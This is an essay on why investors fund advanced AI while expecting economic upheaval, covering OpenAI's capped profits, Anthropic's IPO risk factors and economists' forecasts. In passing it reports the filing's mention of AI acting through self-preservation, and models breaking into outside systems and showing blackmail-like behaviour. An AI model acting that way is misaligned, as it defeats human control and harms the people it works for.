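# Why investors fund advanced AI despite expecting it to disrupt the existing economic order

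## The puzzle stated as five premises

Investors now put hundreds of billions of dollars a year into advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The money pays for data centers, computer chips, and leading AI laboratories such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Executives at these laboratories expect the technology to change the economy profoundly, and some fear much worse. When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in 2026, it warned buyers of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

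A share is a claim on a company's future profits. It has value only while courts enforce the claim and money buys things. Investors in AI therefore seem to be paying for a technology that could remove the conditions their returns depend on.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can do, though definitions vary and companies have written their own into contracts. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. Transformative AI is defined by its effects rather than its abilities, as AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *AI's race to transform the world before the money runs out*, a Reuters analysis (Eisenhammer, 2026), reports that Anthropic's backers expect a change of this size, saying AI will be more transformative than the steam engine and the industrialization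 it powered. The economic order is the arrangement of enforceable property, money, markets, wages and taxes on which investment returns depend.

With those terms in place, the puzzle consists of five premises:

1. Investors fund advanced AI to earn financial returns.
2. They believe that its success may well upend the economic order.
3. If that happens, their returns will be lost or worthless.
4. Their funding makes that outcome likelier or sooner.
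5. People seeking returns do not knowingly help to destroy them.

Each premise sounds reasonable alone, but the five cannot all be true. If premises 2, 3 and 4 are true, investors are helping to bring about an event that would wipe out their returns. By premise 1, investors want those returns, and by premise 5, people who want returns do not act this way. Rejecting any one premise removes the contradiction.

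The word "knowingly" matters here because premises 3 and 4 could both be true without contradiction if investors had never thought about them. There is a real conflict only if investors believe premises 2, 3 and 4.

The AI researcher David Krueger summarized the puzzle in testimony to Canadian members of parliament, available on openparliament.ca. He said that investors, and especially the people building the technology, take seriously the possibility of AGI and superintelligence within a few years. For anyone who does, he said, the investment is "certainly justified", except that it is also incredibly dangerous, because an AI that kills everybody would also kill the investors.

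People who try to explain the investors' behavior end up denying or weakening at least one premise.

| Explanation | Premise in doubt | What its supporters hold |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance or disbelief | 2 | Investors have not considered an upheaval, or do not expect one |
| Doubts about timing | 3 | The upheaval will come late enough for investors to collect their profits or sell first |
| Confidence in property | 3 | Shares will keep their value through the upheaval, or gain |
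| Powerlessness | 4 | AI will arrive just as soon if any one investor stays out |
| Insurance | 3, and partly 1 | AI shares will pay most when wages and other assets fall |
| Control | 1 | Investors want influence over AI and over the people who run it |
| Techno-optimism | 1 | Investors want the technology to exist, whatever it earns them |

The boundaries are loose. An investor can disbelieve premise 3 or 4 as easily as premise 2, and one who doesn't expect the upheaval for another forty years could fairly deny premise 2 over any period that matters to a fund.

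### Why "may well" matters

Another resolution of the puzzle needs none of these explanations. Premise 2 is only that success *may well* upend the order, and a gamble that could end in ruin can still have a high expected return (the average of the possible returns, weighted by their probabilities).

Suppose an investor puts $100 into an AI company and sees a 20% chance of collapse, which would make the stake worthless. The investor also sees a 50% chance that AI disappoints and the stake falls to $60, and a 30% chance that AI succeeds inside a working economy and the stake grows to $600. The expected value is 0.2 × $0 + 0.5 × $60 + 0.3 × $600 = $210. The investor expects, on average, to more than double the money despite believing there is a 20% chance of collapse.

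More generally, if the probability of collapse is *q*, the investor breaks even when the average payout in all other cases is 1/(1 − *q*) times the stake. That is 1.25 times the stake at a 20% chance of collapse, double at 50%, and tenfold at 90%. These figures may overstate the payout needed, because a collapse would also wipe out the savings account where the investor might otherwise have kept the money. Tenfold gains happen in venture investing, but they become harder to imagine as companies grow. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, so a tenfold gain from there would make it worth nearly $10 trillion.

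Premise 5 has two possible readings. If it means that people never risk ruin for gain, it is false, because people do so when they drill for oil in unproven ground. If it means only that people do not bring about a loss they regard as nearly certain, it is very plausible, but then "may well" is too weak to produce a contradiction. The strength of the puzzle therefore depends on how likely investors think they are to lose everything, and few publish an estimate.

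The arithmetic also counts only the $100. An investor who dies in the collapse loses more than a stake, and so does everyone who never invested. Expected return can explain why someone seeking money takes the bet, but it doesn't show that the bet is sensible for someone who also wants to stay alive.

### Displacement, reordering and collapse

"Upend the economic order" covers outcomes with very different consequences for a shareholder, and premise 3 is much more believable for some of these outcomes than for others.

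The mildest form of disruption is displacement, in which income moves between firms, or from workers to owners, while property and markets hold. There are early signs of this. Eisenhammer cites Stanford University research which found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 was 19% lower in fields exposed to AI, such as accounting and paralegal work, than in jobs that are hard for AI to replicate, such as cleaning and building. When a firm hires fewer junior accountants and pays an AI company for the work instead, money that would have gone to wages becomes the AI company's revenue. That may be a disaster for the junior accountants, but it is how the AI company's shareholders expect to make money.

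Even investors who want only an ordinary profit depend on a good deal of displacement. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia Business School whom Eisenhammer also cites, estimates that the American AI sector would need roughly $3.55 trillion in yearly revenue by 2032 for investors to make 10% on the money they are putting in. The sector now earns a fraction of that, and much of the difference would have to come from other businesses' existing sales, workers' wages, or markets that do not exist yet. Even with that displacement, investors can lose money by paying too much, as American railroad owners did in the Panic of 1873, while the trains and the courts that handled the bankruptcies kept running.

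Reordering goes further because it changes the rules of property, tax or money, and owners may keep much less. During the French Revolution, parliament abolished the nobles' remaining feudal dues without compensation in 1793, and the state seized and sold the estates of nobles who had fled abroad. France still had property and markets afterwards, and the buyers owned those estates, but many of the earlier owners had lost heavily. *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, connects that history with the fate of capital after AGI. The question in its title applies to any reordering, because owners can keep anything from nothing to everything. A government that taxed away most of the profits of AI, or took over the laboratories, would put their shareholders in a similar position. Premise 3 is possible here, but it depends on what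 the new rules are and who writes them.

Collapse is disruption after which nobody can enforce financial claims, or nobody is left to hold them. The clearest example is Krueger's case of an AI that kills everybody. Premise 3 is true of collapse almost by definition, since shares are worthless if nobody can enforce or hold them.

Transformative AI need not bring collapse, or even reordering. During the Industrial Revolution, handloom weavers lost their living, but British courts kept enforcing contracts and the government kept paying interest on its debt. Some writers expect owners to keep their wealth through the arrival of AI as well. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarizes one such argument: if humanity survives the arrival of AI that does all the work, everyone's existing capital will grow at the same rate, and today's inequality of wealth will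 become permanent. In that future, shareholders would get richer while workers would have almost nothing of value to sell.

The five premises conflict only for an investor who has the same grade of disruption in mind throughout. An investor may accept premise 2 with displacement in mind ("of course AI will upend things") and accept premise 3 only for collapse, and those two beliefs are compatible. The conflict is sharpest for an investor who thinks collapse is a serious possibility.

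### How much money, and whose

Four companies account for most of the spending on equipment. For 2026, Amazon expects capital spending (on buildings, chips and other lasting equipment) of $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined plans at $720–740 billion, of which they had spent over $515 billion by the end of September. Not all of this spending is for AI. Two laboratories, OpenAI and Anthropic, raised about $305 billion between them. OpenAI completed a $122 billion round in the spring (Bloomberg, 2026, *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round*). Anthropic raised $65 billion in May (Anthropic, 2026). In November it raised another $91.6 billion from its initial public offering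 (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, and about $26.0 billion from a private sale to seven technology companies (Anthropic, 2026). Adding the laboratories' $305 billion to the capital spending would count some dollars twice, because laboratories pay cloud companies for computing and cloud companies use the revenue to build more data centers.

For premise 4, it matters where an investor's money goes. Primary investment gives a company new money, while secondary investment buys shares from an earlier owner. Of the 1,127 million shares in Anthropic's IPO, the company sold about 1,103 million and kept the proceeds. Earlier shareholders sold the other 23.6 million and received a little under $2 billion. The primary money helps pay for a plan to spend $518 billion over the coming years, which Eisenhammer reports from the prospectus, so it plausibly makes powerful AI arrive sooner. Someone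 who bought the same shares on the stock exchange a week later gave Anthropic nothing directly. Secondary buyers still have some influence, though less, because early investors pay more for shares they know they can resell.

Investors differ enough that no single explanation is likely to fit them all. Founders, for example, mostly contribute work and ideas in exchange for their shares. According to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026), Anthropic's founders told prospective shareholders that they had started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. If they were sincere, premise 1 does not describe them well.

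It describes venture funds well. These funds invest other people's money in young companies, typically for about ten years, and their managers keep a share of the gains. Altimeter Capital and Sequoia Capital were among the leaders of Anthropic's May round. GIC also co-led the round, according to Quartz (2026), but it is a sovereign fund, which invests on behalf of a state, in this case Singapore. A sovereign fund can wait longer than a venture fund, and the state behind it may want more from AI than a financial return.

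Large technology companies invest both in their own data centers and in shares of AI laboratories. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) reports that Amazon, NVIDIA and the Japanese investment group SoftBank together promised $110 billion of OpenAI's funding round. Of Amazon's $50 billion, $35 billion depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. Amazon and NVIDIA also sell computing and chips to AI laboratories, so part of what they invest can come back to them as revenue long before the shares pay anything.

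At the start of 2026, these companies could still count on profits from their everyday businesses. *‘We could hit a wall’* (2026) said the cash from those businesses gave Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft some protection if AI progress stalled. That protection has since weakened. Fitzgerald calculates that the free cash flow of the four big spenders, the cash left after capital spending, fell to about $62 billion in the year to September, from $209 billion a year earlier.

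Lenders get back only the loan plus interest, even if the company's value grows tenfold, so they can't expect the high returns that can tempt shareholders. A lender who saw a 20% chance of collapse before repayment, and counted that as losing the whole loan, would need to charge 25% interest over the life of the loan to break even. More immediately, Van Nieuwerburgh warns that much of the debt behind AI infrastructure is so leveraged that a modest fall in demand could cause much larger losses.

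Ordinary savers also invest in AI. Some do so deliberately, and Anthropic set aside up to 20% of its IPO shares for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). Many more own index funds, which hold every company in a market index, usually in proportion to its market value. A handful of technology companies make up an outsized part of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, so millions of people have money in AI without having decided to put it there, and "knowingly" hardly applies to them. On October 30, 2026, the index fell 1.8%, and these savers shared the loss. It fell partly because traders doubted that the spending on AI would pay off, not because they feared AI would succeed too well.

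## What AI companies have told their investors

Premise 2 is hard to check directly because people outside an investment fund can't see what its managers believe about AI. It is easier to establish what AI companies told those managers, because much of it is in writing. Investors funded OpenAI and Anthropic even though both companies had warned them that the technology might end in catastrophe or change the role of money.

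### OpenAI's capped profits

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 it wanted billions of dollars for computing power and set up a partnership, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money. In its announcement, OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company. Investors agreed in advance to a maximum return, which for the first round was 100 times their investment. The nonprofit owned any returns above that. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If the stake would otherwise have earned $5 billion, the other $4 billion would go to the nonprofit.

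OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. It wrote that if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and employees. The first investors therefore agreed by contract that if AI produced extraordinary wealth, most of it would not be theirs. Even with the cap, an investor who expected either the full hundredfold return or nothing would break even at a 1% chance of success.

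Every investor also signed an agreement that OpenAI's duty to its Charter, a statement of its principles, came before their financial stake, even if they lost all of it. Only board members without a stake could vote on payouts. OpenAI was willing to merge with another organization to avoid a competitive race, "even if it means reduced or zero payouts to investors". Its list of the dangers of AGI included "an out-of-control economy that grows without resulting in improvements to human lives".

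Two months later, the journalist Connie Loizos interviewed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on stage in San Francisco. According to TechCrunch, when Loizos asked how OpenAI would make money, Altman answered that it had never had any revenue and had no plans for any. He said it had made investors "a soft promise" that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system to work out how to earn them a return. When the audience laughed, Altman said that was all right, but that he really did expect this to happen.

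Such a promise is unenforceable and is not a business plan. But it does assume that markets will still exist after AGI arrives, and that the returns investors earn in them will be worth having.

In the operating agreement of OpenAI Global, LLC, which later took over the partnership's role, OpenAI warned investors that they could lose their capital and see no return. It advised them to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation", since it may be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post ...". It added that the company might never make a profit and had no obligation to make one.

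The remark about money concerns what happens if OpenAI succeeds, whereas any start-up can warn that it may fail. This makes it close to premise 3, since an investor could make a profit and then find that the money no longer matters much. But "difficult to know" is weaker than premise 3, because it allows that money might matter as much as ever.

Few of OpenAI's investors probably thought of themselves as donors. One of the earliest was the charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and a foundation can literally treat an investment as a donation. Another was the venture firm Khosla Ventures, which has to earn a profit for its clients. Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in July 2019, would have had trouble explaining a donation of that size to its shareholders.

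### What replaced the cap

OpenAI removed the cap on its investors' returns in October 2025, and they now hold ordinary shares. Its for-profit arm became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' profits. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and a right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

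Suppose OpenAI comes to be worth $10 trillion, and the old caps would have added up to $1 trillion. Under the 2019 terms, the nonprofit would have owned the other $9 trillion. With 26% of the shares, it would instead own $2.6 trillion, plus whatever the extra right brings in.

Altman had written to employees in May 2025 that the capped structure made sense when it looked as though one AGI effort might dominate, but not in a world with many great AGI companies.

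This argument has some merit. A ceiling on profits matters most if a single company might collect a large share of the world's income, and competition makes that less likely. But if competition keeps returns below the cap, the cap costs investors nothing, and simplicity is almost the only reason to remove it. Removing it is worth money only to investors who think their returns might exceed it. That was plausible for later investors, because OpenAI had said in 2019 that it expected to give them lower caps. Some had made part of their funding depend on the restructuring, which would be unusual for a donor.

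### Anthropic's prospectus

OpenAI was a private company and could choose its own words for a small group of investors, whereas Anthropic had to warn the public. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. Most of the form is the prospectus, which describes the company and the offering to potential buyers.

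Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) had already reported the filing's best-known warning, of catastrophic or existential risks to humanity, in late September. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the whole sentence. Anthropic wrote that concerns "have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", regulators and others that sufficiently advanced AI, without proper safeguards, could pose such risks, particularly if people misused it, weaponized it or let it operate with a high degree of autonomy. Anthropic gave three reasons why AI systems might "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention": misalignment with what people intend, mistakes in specifying a system's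 goals, and self-preservation.

Other warnings describe something closer to a reordering than a collapse. Anthropic wrote that widespread AI could "concentrate power and wealth both within and between countries" in ways that harm society and destabilize the geopolitical order. Nolan also lists possible nationalization, the more concrete threat to a shareholder, among the political risks in the filing.

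Anthropic also warned that a catastrophic AI incident could cause so much harm that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover it. Victims would then have to collect from the company itself, and shareholders could lose their whole stake, but no more. This warning applies to a disaster short of collapse, in which courts, claimants and insurers remain in place.

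Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, also found the filing narrow. He complained in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026) that each harm appears only as a possible cost to Anthropic. The passages that Ortutay quotes fit this description. For instance, Anthropic warned that AI could advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", and told investors that its business might suffer as a result. A prospectus is meant to cover risks to the investment, so even a buyer who read all of it would learn little about how AI might affect the rest of their life.

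The filing also bears on premise 4. Anthropic told buyers that its success depended on building the most capable models, and that capabilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures, a passage quoted in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes an amendment filed a week later, on November 2. In it, Anthropic added that it "may imminently" reach the threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for matching safety measures to its models' abilities. Anyone who bought shares from the company after that was funding a laboratory that had said its AI might soon speed up AI research dramatically.

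Mills counts 69,800 words in Anthropic's risk section, compared with 15,600 for the one in Meta's prospectus. But length is weak evidence that a company's technology threatens humanity, since the risk section of Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company whose machines pose no such threat, has 50,400 words. Much of Anthropic's section covers ordinary business problems. For example, the company has committed to spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing and must make some of those payments even if customers leave.

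Other AI companies provide less material for comparison. SpaceX, which develops AI models as well as rockets, went public in June 2026, and its risk factors filled 38 pages, compared with 93 pages for Anthropic's. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reports that OpenAI submitted an S-1 that same month through a confidential process, which allows the SEC's staff to review a draft before the public sees it.

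### What a risk factor is

In American securities law, a risk factor is something that makes an investment speculative or risky, and the SEC requires companies to discuss the material ones (Item 105 of Regulation S-K). A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both its probability and its magnitude.

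Under that test, a company can have good reason to list an event that it thinks very unlikely. A 1% chance of losing a tenth of next year's sales is probably not worth a paragraph, but a 1% chance of losing the whole company may well be. Human extinction would end the company, so readers can infer almost nothing from the warning about how likely Anthropic thinks extinction is.

Companies also have a strong incentive to list too many risks. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if a registration statement misstated a material fact or left out a required one, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can be liable too. Leaving out a risk that later comes true could cost billions of dollars, while adding an unnecessary warning takes a lawyer a few hours. Warnings also protect optimistic forecasts, because judges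 often dismiss complaints about a forecast if specific cautions accompanied it. The SEC has tried to shorten these lists by discouraging generic risks and requiring a summary whenever the section runs past 15 pages.

Courts have been harder on companies that describe something as a possibility when it has already happened. A federal appeals court let shareholders pursue claims of this kind against Alphabet in 2021 and Facebook in 2023. That may help explain why Anthropic, according to Mills, told investors that four of its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests and that its models had shown behavior resembling blackmail.

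Another reason for Anthropic to mention extinction was that its own people talked about it in public. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. If the prospectus had ignored the subject, an investor who lost money could have quoted that estimate in court. Anthropic warned in its risk factors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation".

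### Did investors know?

On one reading, these documents prove that investors knew what they were funding. The news site The State of AI argues that talking about existential risk used to carry little risk for Anthropic, because it set the company apart as the careful laboratory. In a prospectus, however, management can face lawsuits over what it says. OpenAI's notice supports this reading even more strongly. Private companies raising money from wealthy or professional investors do not normally have to publish risk factors. No rule obliged OpenAI to speculate about the role of money after AGI, yet it did so, and its investors had to sign the agreement.

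The notice did offer OpenAI some legal protection. Its board might one day have to choose the company's mission over a payout, and an investor who had signed such an agreement would find it hard to sue over that choice. But a statement that the company had no duty to make a profit would have given similar protection. The line about money in a post-AGI world adds little to it, and OpenAI most likely included the line because somebody there thought it was true.

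The opposite reading is that the warnings are legal protection and few people take them literally. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) says the warning is there because securities law requires it. Experienced investors have seen thousands of pages of alarming risk factors from companies that went on to do well, and have learned to skim them, so they may overlook even a warning about the end of the world.

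Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, read the filing closely and had a different complaint. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". In his view, the company mentioned existential risk briefly and only in the passive voice, treated alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) mostly as an everyday engineering matter, and tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible.

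The wording supports Mowshowitz's point about extinction. Anthropic wrote "We believe" when it predicted that AI would transform every sector of the economy, but wrote that concerns about the end of humanity "have been raised". The sentence about extinction gives no probability, although Amodei had given one publicly. Anthropic was more direct about other dangers, stating that its most capable models could meaningfully help people trying to build chemical or biological weapons.

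A company can disclose too much and play down the danger in the same document. The law mainly encourages companies to mention every risk, but a company trying to sell shares would rather describe even the catastrophic ones mildly.

Investors bought the shares despite the warnings. In a second amendment on November 10, Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026). It sold more shares than planned, at $83 each, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) calls the sum it raised a record. Seven weeks after the existential-risk warning became public, the shares closed their first day of trading at $97.17, 17% above the offer price.

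Buyers could have accepted Amodei's estimate in full and still paid the same price. If they treated his 10% to 25% as the chance of losing everything, they would need an average payout of only 1.11 to 1.33 times their stake if humanity survived to break even. Many people expected Anthropic to do better than that. One therefore can't tell from the share price whether a buyer skipped the risk factors or read them, believed them and thought the odds were good.

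The documents show that OpenAI and Anthropic told their investors about the danger, but not that the investors believed it. Investors also received the warning in different ways. OpenAI's early backers signed an agreement, while buyers in Anthropic's IPO had only a prospectus they could choose to read, with the risk factors starting on page 26.

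## Ignorance and disbelief

People who bought Anthropic's shares may not have read its warnings, or may have read them without believing them. If investors don't expect AI to upend the economic order, premise 2 is false and there is no puzzle to explain.

Investors may not expect an upheaval for several reasons, though. A saver with a pension in an index fund may never have considered the possibility. A professional analyst may know about it but consider it outside the job. A fund manager may have heard the warnings and dismissed them as marketing. An economist may have worked through what very capable AI would do and concluded that the economy would absorb it. The saver and the analyst are ignorant in the sense that they have no opinion on whether the upheaval will come, while the fund manager and the economist believe it won't. If an event draws everyone's attention to the subject, ignorant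 investors should react and disbelieving ones should stay calm.

### A question for somebody else

In September 2026, shortly before Anthropic's IPO, people inside the company warned publicly that AI could get out of control and destroy humanity. Peck (2026) asked people in finance whether they cared in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the financial-information company S&P, answered "No." He said investors were not asking whether a company would end civilization, and that it "isn't necessarily a question that comes up in our meetings".

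Analysts and fund managers have ordinary professional reasons for leaving the question out. An analyst's job is to compare companies, and an event that destroyed all of them would not change their ranking. Clients judge a fund manager against an index or other managers, and after such an event no clients would remain to credit a manager who had predicted it. Someone in either job can spend a whole career without forming a view on premise 2.

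Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the brokerage Siebert, had at least considered the possibility of disaster. He found it "telling" that Anthropic's own founder had put a number on the odds, but he worried far more about operational and security failures. He gave the example of CrowdStrike, a security company that lost a good part of its market value after it released a faulty software update.

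Mandeep Singh, who heads technology research at Bloomberg Intelligence, thought the danger might even help AI companies. If models are powerful enough to threaten everyone, companies and governments have to spend money on AI to defend themselves, even if they would otherwise have considered it optional.

This argument covers displacement and ordinary disasters, but not collapse. A hospital that fears AI-assisted hackers will pay for AI that finds its security holes first, and will keep paying as the hackers' models improve. But this can only happen if the hospital, its budget and the banks survive the danger. An investor who accepts the argument is therefore picturing something much milder than what the Anthropic insiders described.

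Paul Kedrosky, an investor, told Peck that investors were "all over the map". Some feared that talk of doom would lead the White House to take a share of the company and dilute the other shareholders' stakes. These investors worried more about the government than about the AI, and the change they feared to the economic order was small.

Peck spoke to a handful of people, two of whom study companies rather than invest in them. Surveys cover more investors but different topics.

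### What fund managers were asked

Bank of America surveys professional fund managers every month. Its November 2026 survey covered 169 investors who together managed $461 billion, according to *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006* (John, 2026). One question asks for the biggest "tail risk", an unlikely event that would do markets great harm. Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026) reports that an AI bubble was the most common answer, at 34%, up from 23% in October. The second most common fear was that the big cloud companies would struggle with their growing debts.

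A record 38% of respondents also thought that companies were overinvesting, and 52% expected at least one of the big cloud companies to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. When the bank asked where a credit event (a default or something close to one) was most likely to start, 38% chose those companies' bonds and 30% private credit, according to HedgeCo Insights' *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026).

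Quartz reported that AI topped fund managers' list of tail risks in October 2025. A month later, according to Fortune (2025), they judged for the first time in two decades that companies were overinvesting. In February 2026, about 35% of them said companies were overinvesting, according to Bloomberg's *BofA Survey Shows Investor Worry Over Capex Race At Record High* (2026). Fund managers were cutting their holdings of technology shares that month, but were more bullish overall than at any time since June 2021.

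People who fear an AI bubble worry that AI will earn too little to justify what companies have spent on it, which is nearly the opposite of the upheaval in premise 2. The managers in the November survey held just 3.6% of their assets in cash, and only 3% of them predicted a recession. They were investing for an economy much like the present one, in which some technology companies might have overspent.

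None of the reported questions covered how likely AGI is, or whether AI could change or end property rights. The managers ranked AI first in a separate question about possible sources of market disruption, but EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Rank AI Bubble as Top Market Tail Risk* (2026) points out that the two questions measure different things, and even a bad month for software shares can count as market disruption. The tail-risk question also doesn't capture small probabilities. A manager who saw a 30% chance of a bubble and a 5% chance of collapse would give the same answer as one who had never thought about collapse. The survey therefore shows what fund managers worry about most, but not whether they believe premise 2.

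### AGI as a fundraising story

Fund managers who have heard the warnings can still dismiss them as salesmanship. The journalist Brian Merchant argued in detail that they are salesmanship in a late 2024 report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. The report opens with the example of Altman's promise to ask a future AI how to earn investors a return. Merchant wrote that OpenAI began without a business model, when low interest rates made money easy to raise and investors were backing loss-making companies such as Uber and WeWork for the scale of their ambitions. In Merchant's account, the industry badly needed something new to sell after rates rose and several fashionable technologies failed. The prospect of AGI then gave investors a reason to keep investing and helped AI companies win corporate customers and recruit researchers.

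Even the term "artificial intelligence" started as a way to attract funding. John McCarthy said in 1973 that he coined it while trying to get money for a summer study in 1956. The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, says it has been a marketing term since its first use.

Even if all of this is true, the story may also be true and its tellers sincere. Merchant quotes a May 2015 email in which Altman told Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". Altman was not writing for the public, but he was trying to persuade Musk to help start a laboratory.

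The fundraising story is an awkward explanation of investors' behavior, because a pitch brings in money only from people who believe it or expect to find others who will. If AGI talk really has drawn in hundreds of billions of dollars, many investors must find AGI credible, which puts them closer to accepting premise 2 than to rejecting it. Investors who see through the pitch must have another reason to buy. They might like the revenue, which is what Singh told Peck investors were looking at.

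Part of the argument for this claim is also out of date. Mocle (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, called AGI "a marketing tool and investment pitch" on the grounds that AI was unreliable, that few American industries had adopted it, and that more computing power no longer improved it much. Models have improved greatly since then. By November 2026, even Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who doubt most forecasts of explosive change, described rapid progress on tasks where success is easy to check and expected AI's abilities to keep improving quickly.

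In *The left is missing out on AI*, Kagan-Kans (2026) criticizes people on the left for hating, mocking and ignoring AI all at once, when it might affect billions of lives. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) accept that AI executives may have selfish reasons for their warnings, but argue that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. An executive can profit from a warning that is true, so investors can't tell whether a warning is true from its source alone.

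AI's growing abilities do not prove that an upheaval is coming. A skeptic can concede that AI works very well and still hold that the economy changes slowly.

### Capable AI in a slow economy

Many economists hold roughly that view. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked about AI's abilities and its economic effects separately. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project, which has the same title, 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 forecasters with excellent records, and 401 members of the public took part between October 2025 and February 2026.

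Economists read three descriptions of AI in 2030 and gave the probability that each would be the closest to reality. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all of those that would take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and does years of research in months or days. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable at it as people are today. On average, the economists gave the moderate scenario 47% and the rapid one 14%.

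Yet the median respondent in every group, including the AI experts, expected the American economy to grow by only 2.5% a year. Official and private forecasters typically expect about 2%. When the researchers asked what would happen if the rapid scenario came true, the median economist forecast growth of 3.5% a year by 2050, with 55% of adults in the labor force instead of about 62%, and the richest tenth of households holding 80% of the wealth. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports that AI experts forecast 5.3% growth in that case, and puts the average during the postwar boom at about 4%.

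If the economy grew 3.5% a year, it would reach $54.7 trillion in 2050 instead of $43.7 trillion. Millions of people would lose their jobs, but owners would gain, so a shareholder could look forward to this displacement.

The economists gave several reasons for expecting so little change. Electrification, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity. Power plants, data centers and robotic factories take years to build, and companies take time to learn new tools. Some economists also thought that an aging population, lower immigration and trade wars would offset part of the gain.

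Economists in the survey gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined 61%, and AI experts gave them 62%. When Karger and colleagues broke down the experts' disagreement about long-run outcomes, most of it came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, so two people can agree about the technology and still disagree about premise 2. These results cast doubt on the claim in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) that published growth estimates range so widely mostly because AI researchers expect AGI and economists do not. The survey is better evidence than a comparison of published estimates because the same people answered questions about both the technology and its economic effects.

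The survey covered economists, and investors may think differently. The medians also don't show how much doubt there was. In the rapid scenario, the economists' 80% ranges for growth in 2050 ran from 1% to 7%. Some raised war, social collapse and existential risk in written comments, but the survey's questions covered output, work and wealth, not whether shareholders' claims would still be enforced.

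Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, offer a theory that supports this kind of disbelief. They call advanced AI transformative, but expect people and organizations to set the pace of change, because a new ability has little effect until someone reorganizes work around it. In medicine, for example, AI may well find drugs faster, but a drug still has to go through clinical trials, which take years. They think the delay can be shortened, and want researchers to work out how to make testing faster. They also report a widening gap between AI's results on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

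Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so an investor who agrees with them can expect very large changes without expecting them to come so suddenly that courts, tax offices and companies have no time to adjust.

I find two weaknesses in this as reassurance for a shareholder.

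Slow organizations can lose to fast ones, and a company that fears for its survival may reorganize in months. Delays also hold up benefits more reliably than they prevent harm. A new drug has to wait for a trial, but a criminal who uses AI to attack a power grid doesn't need approval. Kapoor and colleagues recognize the second problem and call for much more work to make society resilient. Their theory gives an investor much stronger grounds to doubt a sudden economic upheaval than to doubt a catastrophe.

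### When disruption became vivid

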